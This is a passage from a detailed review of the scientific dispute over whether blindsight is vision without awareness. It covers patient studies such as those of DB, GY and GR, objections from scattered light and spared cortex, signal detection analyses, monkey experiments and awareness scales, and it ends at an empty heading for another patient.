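# Is blindsight really vision without awareness? The scientific dispute

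## The discovery of blindsight and the first objections to it

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex can respond correctly, far more often than chance, to things shown in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. This ability is called blindsight. Since the 1970s, psychologists and philosophers have treated it as the standard case of perception without awareness, and critics have disputed this interpretation for almost as long. Some suspected that the experiments were flawed or that the brain damage was less complete than it looked. Others thought the patients saw the stimuli faintly but would not call it seeing.

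The primary visual cortex (V1, or striate cortex) lies at the back of the brain and is the first cortical area to receive most of the signals from the eyes. It contains a map of the visual field, so damage to one patch of V1 blinds the matching patch of the field, as Azzopardi and Cowey (2001) explain in *Motion discrimination in cortically blind patients*. V1 on each side of the brain serves the opposite half of the visual field for both eyes, so losing it on one side blinds that half, a condition called hemianopia. Clinicians map the loss by perimetry. The patient looks steadily at a central mark while small lights come on one at a time in different places, and says yes to each one seen. The places where the patient reports no light make up the blind field.

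Damage to the primary visual cortex (V1, or striate cortex) long seemed to cause plain blindness. William James wrote in 1890 that destroying it on both sides left a person totally blind. In 1917 the neurologist George Riddoch described soldiers with bullet wounds to the visual cortex who noticed moving or flickering things in otherwise blind areas, but they were conscious of what they noticed, so the case raised no question about awareness. Monkeys without any V1, however, could still detect stimuli and tell them apart, which suggested that V1 mattered less to monkeys than to people. Lawrence Weiskrantz, a psychologist at Oxford, recalled in *Roots of blindsight* (2004) that Cowey's doctoral work in the 1960s showed that in monkeys missing V1 on one side only, or just part of it on both, the blind areas were not absolute and shrank over time. Foley and Kentridge, in *Type-2 Blindsight*,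 trace the turning point to a change of method in the early 1970s, when researchers began making patients choose between alternatives, as they had been doing with monkeys.

### DB and GY

Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost published first, in 1973. They asked men with brain wounds to move their eyes towards flashes in the blind field that the men said they could not see, and found that their eye movements depended to some extent on where the flash had been. A year later Weiskrantz, Elizabeth Warrington and two colleagues reported on a patient known as DB. After surgery on his right occipital lobe, which contains the right V1, he saw nothing to his left. When the experimenters pressed him to guess, he could tell apart lines of different orientation, and X's from O's. Weiskrantz and colleagues called this blindsight and defined it as "visual capacity in a field defect in the absence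 of acknowledged awareness". Many later definitions drop the cautious word "acknowledged" and speak of vision without awareness.

Readers took two lessons from DB. The first was that blindsight seemed to show visual routes that bypass V1 at work in people. The eye sends signals to ten targets in the brain, and Weiskrantz (1996) points out in *Blindsight revisited* that the routes bypassing V1 contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve. Some run through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, and on to visual areas of the cortex beyond V1. The second lesson was that if DB could choose correctly between an X and an O without being aware of either, a person's success at a visual task does not show whether the person is conscious of what is there.

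Most later research rests on very few people. The most studied is GY, who injured his head in a road accident at the age of eight. According to Phillips's *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), the injury caused almost all of V1 in his left hemisphere to degenerate, except for a small portion at the rear tip that serves the very centre of vision. GY said he had lost all the vision to his right, and remembered walking into lamp-posts as a boy. In one perimetry test, Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed a bright white patch, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, at many points in his visual field. In the right half, he reported it only at the centre and along the vertical midline. Yet in some experiments he has identified the direction of a moving stimulus in that half with almost no errors.

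### Saying yes and choosing

Perimetry is a yes-no task in which the subject says whether a light appeared. Most of the tests that revealed blindsight were forced-choice tasks, in which the stimulus always appears in one of two or more intervals or places and the subject must say which. In one such experiment, which Phillips describes, Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a black disc to GY in the first or second of two 0.6-second intervals. GY had to answer "first" or "second" even if he felt he had seen nothing in either.

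The two tasks can give different results for a reason that has nothing to do with consciousness. Suppose that every interval produces a response in the visual system, and that its level varies at random, from 1 to 4 on an imaginary scale for empty intervals and from 2 to 5 for intervals with a faint light. The subject's sensitivity is how well these two sets of readings separate, and the criterion is how high a reading must be before the subject says yes. A cautious subject who says yes only above 6 will deny every light and look completely blind. If the same subject has to choose which of two intervals contained the light, the better answer is the interval with the higher reading. That answer will be right more often than not, and it doesn't depend on the criterion.

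A single weak signal and a high criterion for saying yes would be enough to explain why a patient does not report seeing a stimulus but then guesses correctly about it. These results therefore need not mean that two visual systems are at work, one conscious and one not.

### Campion, Latto and Smith's challenge

Campion, Latto and Smith (1983) reviewed the published cases in *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?* and concluded that ordinary causes could account for all of them. Light from a target in the blind field might scatter inside the eye and reach healthy parts of the visual field. Some of the primary visual cortex (V1) might have survived the injury. And the patients, like anyone looking at something barely visible, might have used one criterion for saying "I see it" and another for guessing.

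Campion and colleagues tested whether scattered light could explain blindsight. In hemianopic patients, they varied how much direct and scattered light a stimulus gave. In normally sighted people, they placed targets in the natural blind spot, the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no light receptors. A target whose image falls wholly on the disc can be detected only through light that strays beyond it. In both groups, scattered light alone was enough for good "blindsight" performance. This was a problem for any study that had not controlled for scatter, but it did not settle whether DB had relied on it, which would depend on how bright his targets were and what surrounded them. Campion and colleagues also doubted that behaviour alone could ever establish blindsight, and asked for independent anatomical evidence to compare with patients' performance.

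The journal printed their article with commentaries, and the commentators split. Weale called blindsight "a nonproblem", while Torjussen subtitled his reply, *Blindsight* (1983), "Not all unexpected findings are experimental artifacts". Legg, in *Is subcortical vision necessarily mediated by the superior colliculus?*, thought the human experiments might have looked for the wrong thing. In rats, the structures below the cortex that matter for judging brightness respond to large areas of light that change slowly. Researchers had been testing people with small, brief spots, which are poorly suited to finding such a system if humans have one. Meienberg sided with the critics. He noted that patients with half a visual field learn to scan with it, and that they tend to look across when an object is cut off at the midline. He wanted more research on people who had lost V1 on both sides, because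 they have no sighted half to scan with.

Campion and colleagues had preferred to define blindsight by its pathway, as vision that does not go through V1. The philosopher Morton replied in *Scotomas and the visual field* that on this definition a person might be fully aware of what blindsight delivered, and then "it wouldn't be very blind". This was the most useful comment for the later dispute because it separated two questions, whether people can see without V1 and whether they can do so without awareness. Answering the first may not answer the second. If a surviving piece of V1 guided DB's guesses, blindsight is no evidence that other pathways support vision, but his denials of awareness are as puzzling as before. Scattered light weakens the claim about awareness slightly more, because a patient who uses light in the sighted field may well see a dim glow there. Still, scatter and spared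 cortex are mainly arguments about the pathway, whereas the argument from criteria is about awareness and would stand even for a patient with no V1.

### Stray light

Weiskrantz answered the scatter objection with a test that used the natural blind spot of DB's left eye, the optic disc, which lay within the blind half of his field. DB could not detect a light that fell on the disc, but he reliably detected the same light when it fell beside the disc, on working retina still within the blind field. If scattered light had been giving him a cue, he should have detected the light on the disc too. Scatter is therefore hard to accept as an explanation, at least for lights of the intensity Weiskrantz used. Earlier experiments with other lights would each have needed the same check.

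Sheila King, Azzopardi and others later showed that Campion and colleagues had been right about some patients, those from whom surgeons had removed or disconnected an entire cerebral hemisphere, usually to stop severe epilepsy. Reports that such patients had some vision on the blind side had been strong evidence for pathways below the cortex, since they had no working cortex left to serve that side. In *The role of light scatter in the residual visual sensitivity of patients* (1996), King and colleagues tested five of these patients and a sixth who had lost only V1 on one side. They measured how bright a target in the blind field had to be for the patient to detect it, then measured again with a half eyepatch covering the blind half of the retina, so that only scattered light could help.

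In normal lighting, none of the five could respond to targets in the blind field. In dim light they could, but they needed about the same brightness with the patch as without it, which means they were detecting only scattered light. The patient with V1 damage could detect targets, tell them apart and point to them in normal lighting. In dim light he needed far less brightness when the patch was off, so direct light was reaching something in his brain that could use it. Although this comparison relies on one patient, it also suggests something about the route. Losing a hemisphere removes the visual areas around V1 as well as V1 itself, and the remaining structures below the cortex could not support a deliberate response by themselves.

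Better controls also made blindsight look rarer. In *Blindsight in Subjects with Homonymous Visual Field Defects* (1999), Schärli, Harman and Hogben tested nine people with three procedures, controlling for stray light and eye movements. Only one person showed blindsight, in two separate areas of the visual field. That person's injury was in the optic radiation, the bundle of fibres that carries signals to V1, so V1 itself may still have been partly working.

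### Islands of spared cortex

The case for surviving V1 became much stronger with *Residual Vision in a Scotoma* (Fendrich, Wessinger and Gazzaniga, 1992), a study of a man known as CLT who had lost the left half of his visual field through a stroke. The equipment tracked his eye movements and shifted the image to keep each stimulus on one spot of the retina. The researchers found an island of vision in the upper left of the blind field, about one degree across, or roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. CLT could say which of two intervals contained a stimulus shown there, though he reported no awareness of it. He performed at chance all around the island.

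The island's small size matters because a secondary pathway that serves the whole visual field should not produce vision in only one tiny patch. A remnant of V1 would, because V1 is a map of the visual field. A scan showed that some tissue in the relevant region had survived. The same group then tested other people. *Islands of residual vision in hemianopic patients* (Wessinger, Fendrich and Gazzaniga, 1997) again reported patchy vision without acknowledged awareness, and *Variability of residual vision in hemianopic subjects* (Wessinger, Fendrich and Gazzaniga, 1999) reported islands in four of seven people. Ordinary perimetry would miss most of these islands because its test grid is coarse and patients' eyes wander.

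*Blindsight Reconsidered* (Gazzaniga, Fendrich and Wessinger, 1994) used these results to cast doubt on the famous cases. DB's blind field had shrunk over the years from a full half of his visual field to part of the lower left quarter, and it contained a partly sighted area about ten degrees wide, so his first examiners had probably overestimated the damage. Many experiments with him had not monitored his eye movements, and Phillips notes that metal clips in his brain have prevented careful mapping of the lesion. Gazzaniga's laboratory had also studied a 34-year-old woman who had lost V1 on one side to surgery but kept the neighbouring visual areas and the colliculus, which the supposed second route requires. She performed at chance when she tried to look at targets in her blind field.

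Weiskrantz accepted that islands might explain patients like CLT but denied that they explained GY. GY could follow a moving target with his hand along straight and curved paths anywhere in his blind field while his eyes stayed fixed. Islands could account for this only if they were spread densely across the whole of the damaged V1. Brain imaging during a motion task showed activity in other visual areas but none in V1, and a search with an eye tracker, using the same settings as for CLT, found no islands. Gazzaniga and colleagues objected that GY did have some V1 left, but the surviving part was the rear tip, which serves central vision, and the experiments put their stimuli elsewhere. Their stronger objection was that GY was eight when he was hurt, and a child's brain may have rewired itself in ways that an adult's would not, so findings from him may not apply to most patients.

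A negative result in blindsight, such as that of the woman who failed, depends heavily on the stimulus. Weiskrantz describes a test in which GY performed at chance when a patch of light faded in and out gently, but almost perfectly when it came and went a little more sharply. Monkeys offer a cleaner test of the anatomy because experimenters can remove V1 completely and confirm that they have done so, and the monkeys still see something afterwards. Gazzaniga and colleagues replied that monkeys keep far more vision than people after such lesions. This is a fair objection, and it limits how much the monkey results can prove about DB.

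### The anatomical evidence since

Four decades after Campion and colleagues asked for anatomical evidence, *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia* (Willis, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) compared lesions with performance in the largest set of patients so far tested by one method. The team took brain scans of 39 people with V1 damage and marked out each lesion by hand. All 39 did a forced-choice test in which a patch of drifting stripes appeared in the blind field in one of two intervals. Some also tried to detect moving dots, or pictures of faces and places. The team classified 20 of the 39 as having blindsight, a much higher share than the 20 per cent that Gazzaniga and colleagues quote from two surveys of the 1980s. But Willis and colleagues counted any above-chance performance as blindsight, whether or not the patient was aware of the stimulus.

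The amount of V1 a patient had lost was unrelated to performance on any of the three tests. Damage to hMT+/V5, an area outside V1 that responds strongly to motion, mattered more. None of the eight patients with damage there could detect the dots or the pictures, and only two, who had small amounts of damage to the area, did well with the stripes. But seven people with an intact hMT+/V5 also performed at chance with the stripes. A whole-brain analysis linked poor performance to loss of tissue in a stretch of the optic radiation.

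This is the kind of evidence Campion and colleagues wanted, and it goes against the idea that blindsight depends only on how much V1 is left. But it does not rule out islands of surviving V1, because the total percentage lost is a poor guide to whether the part serving a particular spot has survived. The group tested a single location in each patient and did not search the blind field point by point, as Fendrich and colleagues had done. The evidence from the optic radiation is also ambiguous. Its fibres run mainly to V1, so damage there could impair vision either by cutting off a route to hMT+/V5 or by depriving a surviving piece of V1 of input. The region that Willis and colleagues found overlaps the direct route to hMT+/V5 but does not lie at its centre. On balance, the study favours a role for cortex beyond V1, as does the evidence from patients who had lost a hemisphere.

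The study provides almost no evidence about awareness because the group did not measure it systematically. A better map of the lesions could not have filled this gap, because a patient might consciously see a weak signal that reached hMT+/V5 directly, or be unaware of one that came through V1.

### The objection that anatomy leaves standing

The remaining objection concerns patients' criteria for reporting that they see something. Gazzaniga and colleagues argued again in 1994 that perimetry makes the blind field look too large, because it relies on a simple yes and patients who are unsure tend to keep quiet. Forced-choice tests inside the mapped area will then naturally find some vision. Weiskrantz thought the matter was closed, since experimenters had induced a patient to shift the criterion over a wide range without changing sensitivity to a light in the blind field. But sensitivity should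 stay the same whether or not the patient is aware of the light. The result shows that sensitivity and criterion are separate, which the critics had never denied.

The same difficulty affects the most striking result in monkeys. Cowey and Stoerig studied monkeys that had lost V1 on one side but could accurately locate lights in the blind field. Using the sighted field, they trained the monkeys to press a panel whenever no light appeared. When a light came on in the blind field, the monkeys pressed the panel for "no light". Weiskrantz read this as blindsight in an animal. But pressing the panel is a yes-no answer, and a monkey with a high criterion for reporting a light would also press it after dimly seeing one.

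The argument required measuring sensitivity independently of the criterion in both kinds of task, with the same patient and the same stimuli. Azzopardi and Cowey did this in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* (1997). Phillips has since developed the objection into a full account of blindsight as weak conscious vision.

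## Signal detection tests of whether cautious answering explains blindsight

Using signal detection theory, experimenters can calculate a subject's sensitivity and criterion separately from the same answers. Its simplest form, the equal-variance model, assumes that the internal response on trials without a stimulus follows a bell-shaped (normal) curve centred on zero. On trials with a stimulus, the internal response follows a second curve of the same width, centred on a higher value. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Experimenters estimate it from two proportions in a yes-no task: hits (yes answers when there was a stimulus) and false alarms (yes answers when there was none).

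d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two peaks to the level at which the subject starts saying yes. A subject with a c of zero favours neither answer, and one with a positive c is reluctant to say yes.

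In a two-interval forced-choice task, subtracting the response in the second interval from the response in the first gives a difference that averages +d' when the stimulus came first and −d' when it came second, so the two averages are 2d' apart. Each interval adds its own random variation, which makes the standard deviation of the difference √2 times that of a single response. Forced-choice d' should therefore be 2d'/√2, or √2 times yes-no d'.

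Phillips puts GY's criterion (c) in a yes-no task at about 2. The table shows how a subject with a yes-no d' of 2 would perform as c rises to 2, if half the yes-no trials contain a stimulus.

| Criterion (c) | Hits | False alarms | Yes-no accuracy | Forced-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 92% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 74% | 92% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.1% | 58% | 92% |

With a criterion of 2, the subject misses about five out of six stimuli but can still pick the right interval on 92% of trials with the same signal.

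### GY's sensitivity to still and moving stimuli

In 1997 Azzopardi and Cowey tested GY on both tasks with the same stimulus and compared him with people who had normal sight. After correction by the √2 rule, the controls were equally sensitive in the two tasks, but GY was significantly more sensitive in the forced-choice task. His caution could not explain the difference, because the comparison had already removed the effect of his response criterion.

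A year later, in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, Azzopardi and Cowey reported tests of GY with static and moving targets. They also gave him a third task, in which he said yes if he saw a stimulus and otherwise guessed whether there had been one. GY's criterion was about 2 in the yes/no task, but close to zero in the forced-choice and guessing tasks. If d' is above about 1, a shift this large is enough to make a patient look blind in one test and sighted in the other, as in the table.

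For moving targets, GY's sensitivity was the same in both tasks, so caution alone could explain the gap in his raw scores. For static targets, his forced-choice sensitivity was again too high for caution alone to explain. The result for motion matters because some of GY's most impressive scores came from tasks with moving stimuli. Azzopardi and Cowey concluded that for such stimuli blindsight could be "nothing more than" a patient's use of different criteria in the two kinds of test.

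The result with static stimuli became the main evidence against the weak-vision account. If a single signal guided both kinds of answer, the two sensitivities should have matched once the effect of the criterion was removed. *The nature of blindsight*, a review of the field, presents the usual inference that some information must be available for choosing but not for detecting, and that this information is unconscious. The measurements do not establish that the information is unconscious, because GY might have had two sources of information without either being unconscious. Azzopardi and Cowey concluded more cautiously that his brain processed the stimulus in an unusual way, perhaps through different mechanisms in the two tasks.

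People with normal vision can show a milder gap between performance and report, and response bias does seem to explain that gap. In 2006 Lau and Passingham showed people a shape followed by a masking figure. The viewers identified the shape equally well whether the mask came 33 or 104 milliseconds later, but at the shorter delay they were less willing to say they had seen it. Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated the experiment in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, and this "relative blindsight" disappeared once they measured performance with a forced-choice task free of bias. GY's result with static targets is harder to dismiss because it remained after a correction for bias.

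### Doubts about the √2 rule

The case against a single signal depends on the √2 rule, and Phillips doubts that the rule holds in general. Nachmias's 1981 study, the first to compare the two tasks, found that their sensitivities did not match. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney reviewed the literature in 2008, found "little reason" to accept the rule, and added evidence against it from their own experiments.

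Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, replied that many apparent failures of the rule may come from poor estimates of yes-no sensitivity. The formula for d' assumes that the two curves have the same width, which is often false in detection tasks. Researchers can avoid this assumption by collecting answers at several levels of the criterion and plotting hits against false alarms as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. According to Michel and Lau, Azzopardi and Cowey had done this and found that the rule held for GY's sighted field and for motion in his blind field, and failed only for static stimuli in the blind field.

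Recent work shows that unequal widths would in any case bias the result in the opposite direction. *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) analysed 11 sets of yes-no data from visual detection tasks. Responses varied about one and a half times as much on trials with a stimulus as on trials without one. On average, the simple formula overstated sensitivity by 29% or 36%, depending on the correction method, and by more for more cautious subjects. For someone as cautious as GY, the formula would therefore tend to overstate yes-no sensitivity and hide part of the gap.

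A general doubt about the rule does not explain why it should hold in GY's sighted field but fail for static stimuli in his blind field. The rule could still fail there for a reason unrelated to awareness.

### A criterion that moves from trial to trial

Azzopardi and Cowey themselves suggested such a reason in 2001, according to Phillips. They proposed that GY's criterion for static stimuli was unstable. Calculations of yes-no sensitivity assume that the subject applies the same criterion throughout, so they underestimate his sensitivity if the criterion shifts.

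Suppose the criterion varies around its average with standard deviation s, independently of the internal response. GY says yes when the response exceeds the criterion at that moment, so variation in the criterion affects the calculation like extra noise in the response. The variance of both curves rises from 1 to 1 + s², and the measured d' falls to d'/√(1 + s²). With s = 1, a true d' of 2 is measured as 1.41. In the forced-choice task GY only has to compare two intervals, so his d' there remains 2.83, or √2 times 2. An experimenter who started from the yes-no figure of 1.41 would expect a forced-choice d' of only 2 and wrongly conclude that the forced-choice task drew on extra information.

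The measured criterion shrinks by the same factor. If s were 1, a measured c of 2 would correspond to an average criterion of about 2.8, so GY would be even more cautious than he appeared. An ROC curve does not remove the problem either, because it allows the two distributions to differ in width, but criterion jitter widens both.

Azzopardi and Cowey also found that GY's answers depended on what had happened on earlier trials. A drifting criterion would be expected to produce this pattern, but the pattern alone does not show that his criterion drifted far enough to account for the whole gap. Still, the static result no longer requires a second signal. Phillips disagrees with Michel and Lau about why GY's criterion would be unstable for static stimuli but not for moving ones.

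Ko and Lau (2012) proposed that both the caution and the instability come from a failure of learning. Someone with normal sight learns how strongly the visual system responds to lights and to nothing, and sets a criterion accordingly. Damage to V1 weakens the responses, but on this model the patient fails to learn the new levels. Suppose a bright light used to produce an average response of 6 and empty trials averaged 0, so the person said yes to anything above the midpoint, 3. After the injury the same light produces an average response of 2. The midpoint is now 1, so a criterion still at 3 gives a c of 2, about the same as GY's. A patient who doesn't know the new levels accurately may also set the criterion differently from one trial to the next.

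The model explains why a patient might stay cautious for years without choosing to. It is less secure as an account of experience. *Deflating inflation*, a critique of this approach, objects that Ko and Lau assume without argument that criteria and confidence ratings reveal what patients experience. The same failure of learning could occur in a patient who sees faintly but refuses to call it sight, or in one who has no visual experience at all.

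### Monkeys without V1

Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys located lights in the blind field in one task, but in another they responded to such lights by pressing the panel for "no light". In the first task, described in *Blindsight in monkeys, lost and (perhaps) found*, a light flashed in one of the four corners of a touch screen and the monkey had to touch that corner. Monkeys without V1 on one side were right more than 90% of the time, even in the blind field. The second task added trials with no flash, on which the monkey had to press the panel, a white square on the sighted side. Mole and Kelly (2006) objected that this task had a more complicated rule, and that remembering it might have narrowed the monkeys' attention to the sighted side, so that they overlooked flashes they could have seen in the simpler task.

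Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, added that Cowey and Stoerig had used different displays in the two tasks, had run them months apart, and had neither measured bias nor tried faint stimuli in the sighted field. Their own experiment addressed all of these points. Two macaques whose left V1 had been removed did both tasks in the same session with identical targets. In the forced-choice task, they looked towards whichever of two places held the target. In the yes-no task, they looked towards a target if there was one and otherwise kept their eyes on the centre.

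Yoshida and Isa first used the forced-choice scores to predict how often the monkeys should find the target in the yes-no task. A score of 90%, for example, could mean that the monkey detected 80% of the targets and guessed correctly on half of the rest.

| Target and monkey | Forced choice correct | Yes-no targets found, predicted | Yes-no targets found, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind field, monkey T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
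| Blind field, monkey A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Faint, sighted field, monkey T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Faint, sighted field, monkey A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The predictions were about right for faint targets in the sighted field, so the change of task alone does not produce the gap. Distraction by the sighted side is not a good explanation either, because Yoshida and Isa tested the blind field in separate blocks. They then varied the proportion of trials with a target, which led the monkeys to shift their criteria, and drew ROC curves from more than 10,000 trials. In the blind field, forced-choice sensitivity was still significantly higher than yes-no sensitivity in both monkeys. The two sensitivities did not differ significantly for faint targets in the sighted field.

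GY's result therefore looks less like a peculiarity of one man injured in childhood. It also doesn't depend on a bias towards saying no, since the monkeys leaned towards yes in the blind field. But an unstable criterion would have lowered their yes-no sensitivity, as it would have lowered his. Yoshida and Isa conclude that the monkeys resemble GY, "whose visual experience per se was completely abolished", but the critics dispute this description of GY.

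### Bets in place of reports

One way round the problem of verbal reports is to ask patients to bet. Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Cowey tried this with GY in 2007. After each guess about whether a stimulus had appeared in his blind field, GY staked either £1 or 50p, according to Scientific American. He won the stake if he was right and lost it otherwise. Persaud (2009) reasons in *Post-decision wagering* that people who are aware that a decision is correct will bet high on it. GY's decisions were correct 70% of the time, but he made the best bet only 48% of the time. Persaud and colleagues concluded that he was unaware of being right.

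Betting also depends on a criterion, however. Someone who dislikes losing money may bet low unless the evidence is very strong. If such a person bet high after 30% of correct answers and only 10% of wrong ones, they would have some insight into which answers were right, yet most of their correct answers would still get the low stake. Phillips therefore argues that GY's poor betting may reflect aversion to loss under uncertainty, a point Schurger and Sher made in 2008.

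The stakes were also a problem. With 70% of his answers correct, GY would gain an average of 40p a trial by always betting £1 and 20p by always betting 50p. He should have bet high every time, whether or not he could tell which answers were right. Because doing so would not have shown awareness, it is hard to see how his failure to do so could show that he lacked it. Later arguments about GY's bets have centred on a 2011 experiment that compared his blind and sighted fields.

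Even a patient whose bets had no relation to accuracy might have only one visual signal. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes a neural network that was trained on visual tasks and then "lesioned" by reducing its first layer's activity to 1% of normal. Weakening the signal this way left the network still able to tell stimuli apart well, but its confidence no longer predicted whether it was right.

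### Choosing the place without the target

In 2008, Persaud and Cowey showed GY a striped patch in the upper or lower part of one half of his visual field and asked him to pick either the location where it had appeared or the one where it had not. In the sighted field, he did better at both tasks as the contrast increased. In the blind field, higher contrast made him worse at avoiding the patch. At high contrast, he chose its location on 64% of trials when told to pick it and on 62% when told to avoid it.

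Persaud and Cowey argued that GY could not have processed the information consciously, because he would then have used it to avoid the target. They also thought the test was free of response bias because it did not ask for a report. Phillips, drawing on work by Snodgrass, counters that GY might have picked the place with the stronger signal as usual, and switched to the other place only when he felt he had seen the target. If he felt this on just 2% of trials, and was right each time, his rate of choosing the target would fall from 64% to 62%. GY's criterion for "seeing" was strict enough to make such a low figure quite possible.

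This explanation fits the numbers but requires GY to have followed an odd strategy. If he had even a faint conscious impression that one place was different, the obvious way to follow the instruction was to choose the other. Phillips considers the strategy natural. He also points out that GY made slow, deliberate choices, and that his errors show information about the target was guiding them. The rival account holds that this information was unconscious, which does not explain why GY could use it to choose one place but could not reverse the choice.

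## What patients report when awareness is measured in other ways

When a spot in GY's blind field moved fast enough, or stood out enough from its background, he said he knew that something had happened. Weiskrantz, Barbur and Sahraie studied this in 1995. GY pressed one of two keys to say which way the spot had moved, guessing if necessary, and one of two others to say whether he had any experience of it at all. Weiskrantz writes that as the contrast fell, GY reported awareness much less often but still judged the direction accurately. At speeds below about 15 degrees per second, he reported no awareness but still judged the direction well.

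Weiskrantz later named these two results type 1 and type 2 blindsight. In type 1, the patient succeeds without reporting any awareness. In type 2, the patient succeeds and reports a feeling, but does not call it seeing. GY showed both in a single experiment, so the types do not divide patients into two groups.

Researchers disagreed about whether GY's feelings were visual, even when describing the same experiment. In a 1993 brain-imaging study by Barbur and colleagues, GY judged the direction of a moving bar. Weiskrantz writes that GY did not "see" or "sense" anything but "knew" that there was movement. Barbur and colleagues wrote, in a passage that Phillips quotes, that GY "verbally reported seeing movement". In his review, *Visual experience and blindsight* (2011), Overgaard found several such remarks in the literature, often contradictory. GY's own account changed too. According to Brogaard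 and Gatzia, in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, he first spoke of a shadow, then of a feeling that something was happening, and said that the shadow had been a metaphor.

Counting GY's reports gave a clearer picture than interpreting them. In *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998), Zeki and ffytche had him judge the direction of moving stimuli in blocks of 50 trials and say on each trial whether he had been aware of anything. In most blocks he either reported no awareness and scored at chance, or reported awareness and scored above chance. In a smaller number he reported no awareness but still scored significantly above chance. He was also sometimes aware of a stimulus but could not tell its direction. Zeki and ffytche concluded that damage to V1 had uncoupled awareness from discrimination, "but only slightly". Brain scans showed weaker activity in hMT+/V5, the motion area, when GY succeeded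 without awareness than with it.

The textbook account depends on the blocks in which GY reported no awareness, and there were few of them. Azzopardi and Cowey suspected that GY had become bored or tired in these blocks and stopped bothering to report faint impressions. This is possible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

### "Seeing" and "being aware"

In the perimetry test that showed GY to be blind to almost everything on his right, Stoerig and Barth had told him to press a key when he saw something. When they repeated the test with the same patches of light but told him to press when he was aware of something, he responded across large parts of the blind field. Weiskrantz had found the same thing in 1980 with a patient known as EY. When asked to report seeing a light, EY seemed densely blind on one side, but when EY had only to report being aware of something, "the fields were practically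 full".

The new wording may have lowered GY's criterion for reporting a single faint visual experience. Or he may have answered two different questions truthfully, saying that he did not see anything but did have a feeling. The two maps of his visual field fit both explanations.

Stoerig and Barth's other experiment bears more directly on what GY experienced. GY compared a stimulus in his blind field with altered versions of it in his sighted field and said which ones matched. According to Overgaard and Mogensen (2014), in *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, he accepted a match for moving stimuli as long as the image was blurred enough. One successful match paired a moving bar with a faint moving texture, and GY was about equally good at telling the direction of each. The match improved when the experimenters showed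 only the beginning and end of the movement. If GY had no visual experience in his blind field, it is hard to see what he was comparing. But he could have been matching how strongly each stimulus gave him a sense of movement.

### The Perceptual Awareness Scale

Overgaard objects that in most blindsight experiments, patients could answer only "seen" or "not seen". A patient with a weak and unfamiliar impression may well find "not seen" the closer fit, and the experimenter then counts that answer as an absence of experience.

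In 2004, Ramsøy and Overgaard looked for a better scale by having people with normal sight design one. They flashed triangles, circles and squares for 16 to 192 milliseconds and asked the viewers to invent their own categories for how clear the experience was. Most settled on four: "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". These became the Perceptual Awareness Scale. When viewers chose "not seen", they identified the shapes no better than chance. In a later experiment that compared the scale with yes-no reports, perception without awareness appeared only with the yes-no reports.

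In the middle steps of the scale, a weak glimpse meant "something was there but I had no idea what it was", and an almost clear image meant "I think I know what was shown". The scale therefore measures partly how clear the experience was and partly whether viewers think they can identify the shape. Anyone who can tell a good guess from a bad one should show some link between ratings and accuracy.

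### Patient GR

*Seeing without Seeing?* (Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues, 2008) was the first study to use the scale with a blindsight patient. GR, a 31-year-old woman, was blind in the upper right quarter of her visual field after a haemorrhage in her left occipital lobe. In the first experiment, letters appeared one at a time in 50 places on a screen, three times in each, and she pressed a key whenever she noticed one. The researchers picked out 11 places in the blind quarter where she had responded once or never.

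In the second experiment a triangle, circle or square appeared for 60, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds, followed by a mask. GR said whether she had seen it and then which shape it was. In the 11 blind places, she called seven of the 33 shapes "seen" and got six of those right. She called the other 26 "not seen" and got 12 right, when guessing would give eight or nine. Overgaard and colleagues took this as blindsight.

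The third experiment was the same except that GR answered on the four-step scale. Brogaard and Gatzia reprint the counts.

| GR's rating in the blind field | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 7 | 0 |
| Almost clear image | 8 | 3 |
| Weak glimpse | 3 | 9 |
| Not seen | 0 | 3 |

She again scored 18 out of 33, but she rated only three shapes "not seen", down from 26 in the second experiment. In both experiments she put seven shapes in the top category, which suggests that in the second she had said "seen" only when an image was clear. She scored above chance only with clear or almost clear images. She was right about three of the other 15 shapes, fewer than the five expected from guessing.

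This is the best illustration of Overgaard's objection, but it is small. Someone guessing at random would get at least 12 of 26 right about one time in eight, so the second experiment hardly established that GR had blindsight. It found no significant link between awareness and accuracy in the blind field, but she was right on 86% of "seen" trials and 46% of the others. With only seven "seen" trials, the experiment could easily have missed a real link, so the two experiments may not disagree.

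Another weakness, which Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) point out in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, is that the shapes appeared in different places and for different durations. A shape shown for a full second in a less damaged part of the field would be easier to identify and more likely to produce an experience than one shown for 60 milliseconds in a more damaged part. Ratings and accuracy would then rise together even if awareness contributed nothing to her answers.

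GR may also have kept some working V1. The evidence for her lesion was a CT scan, which showed lost tissue in the left occipital cortex but could not rule this out. She reported seven clear images in a supposedly blind area, more than GY ever reported for shapes, and some spared cortex would easily explain them. If that is the explanation, her results show how a yes-no question can miss conscious vision, but we can learn little from them about what vision is like without V1.

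### Patient SL

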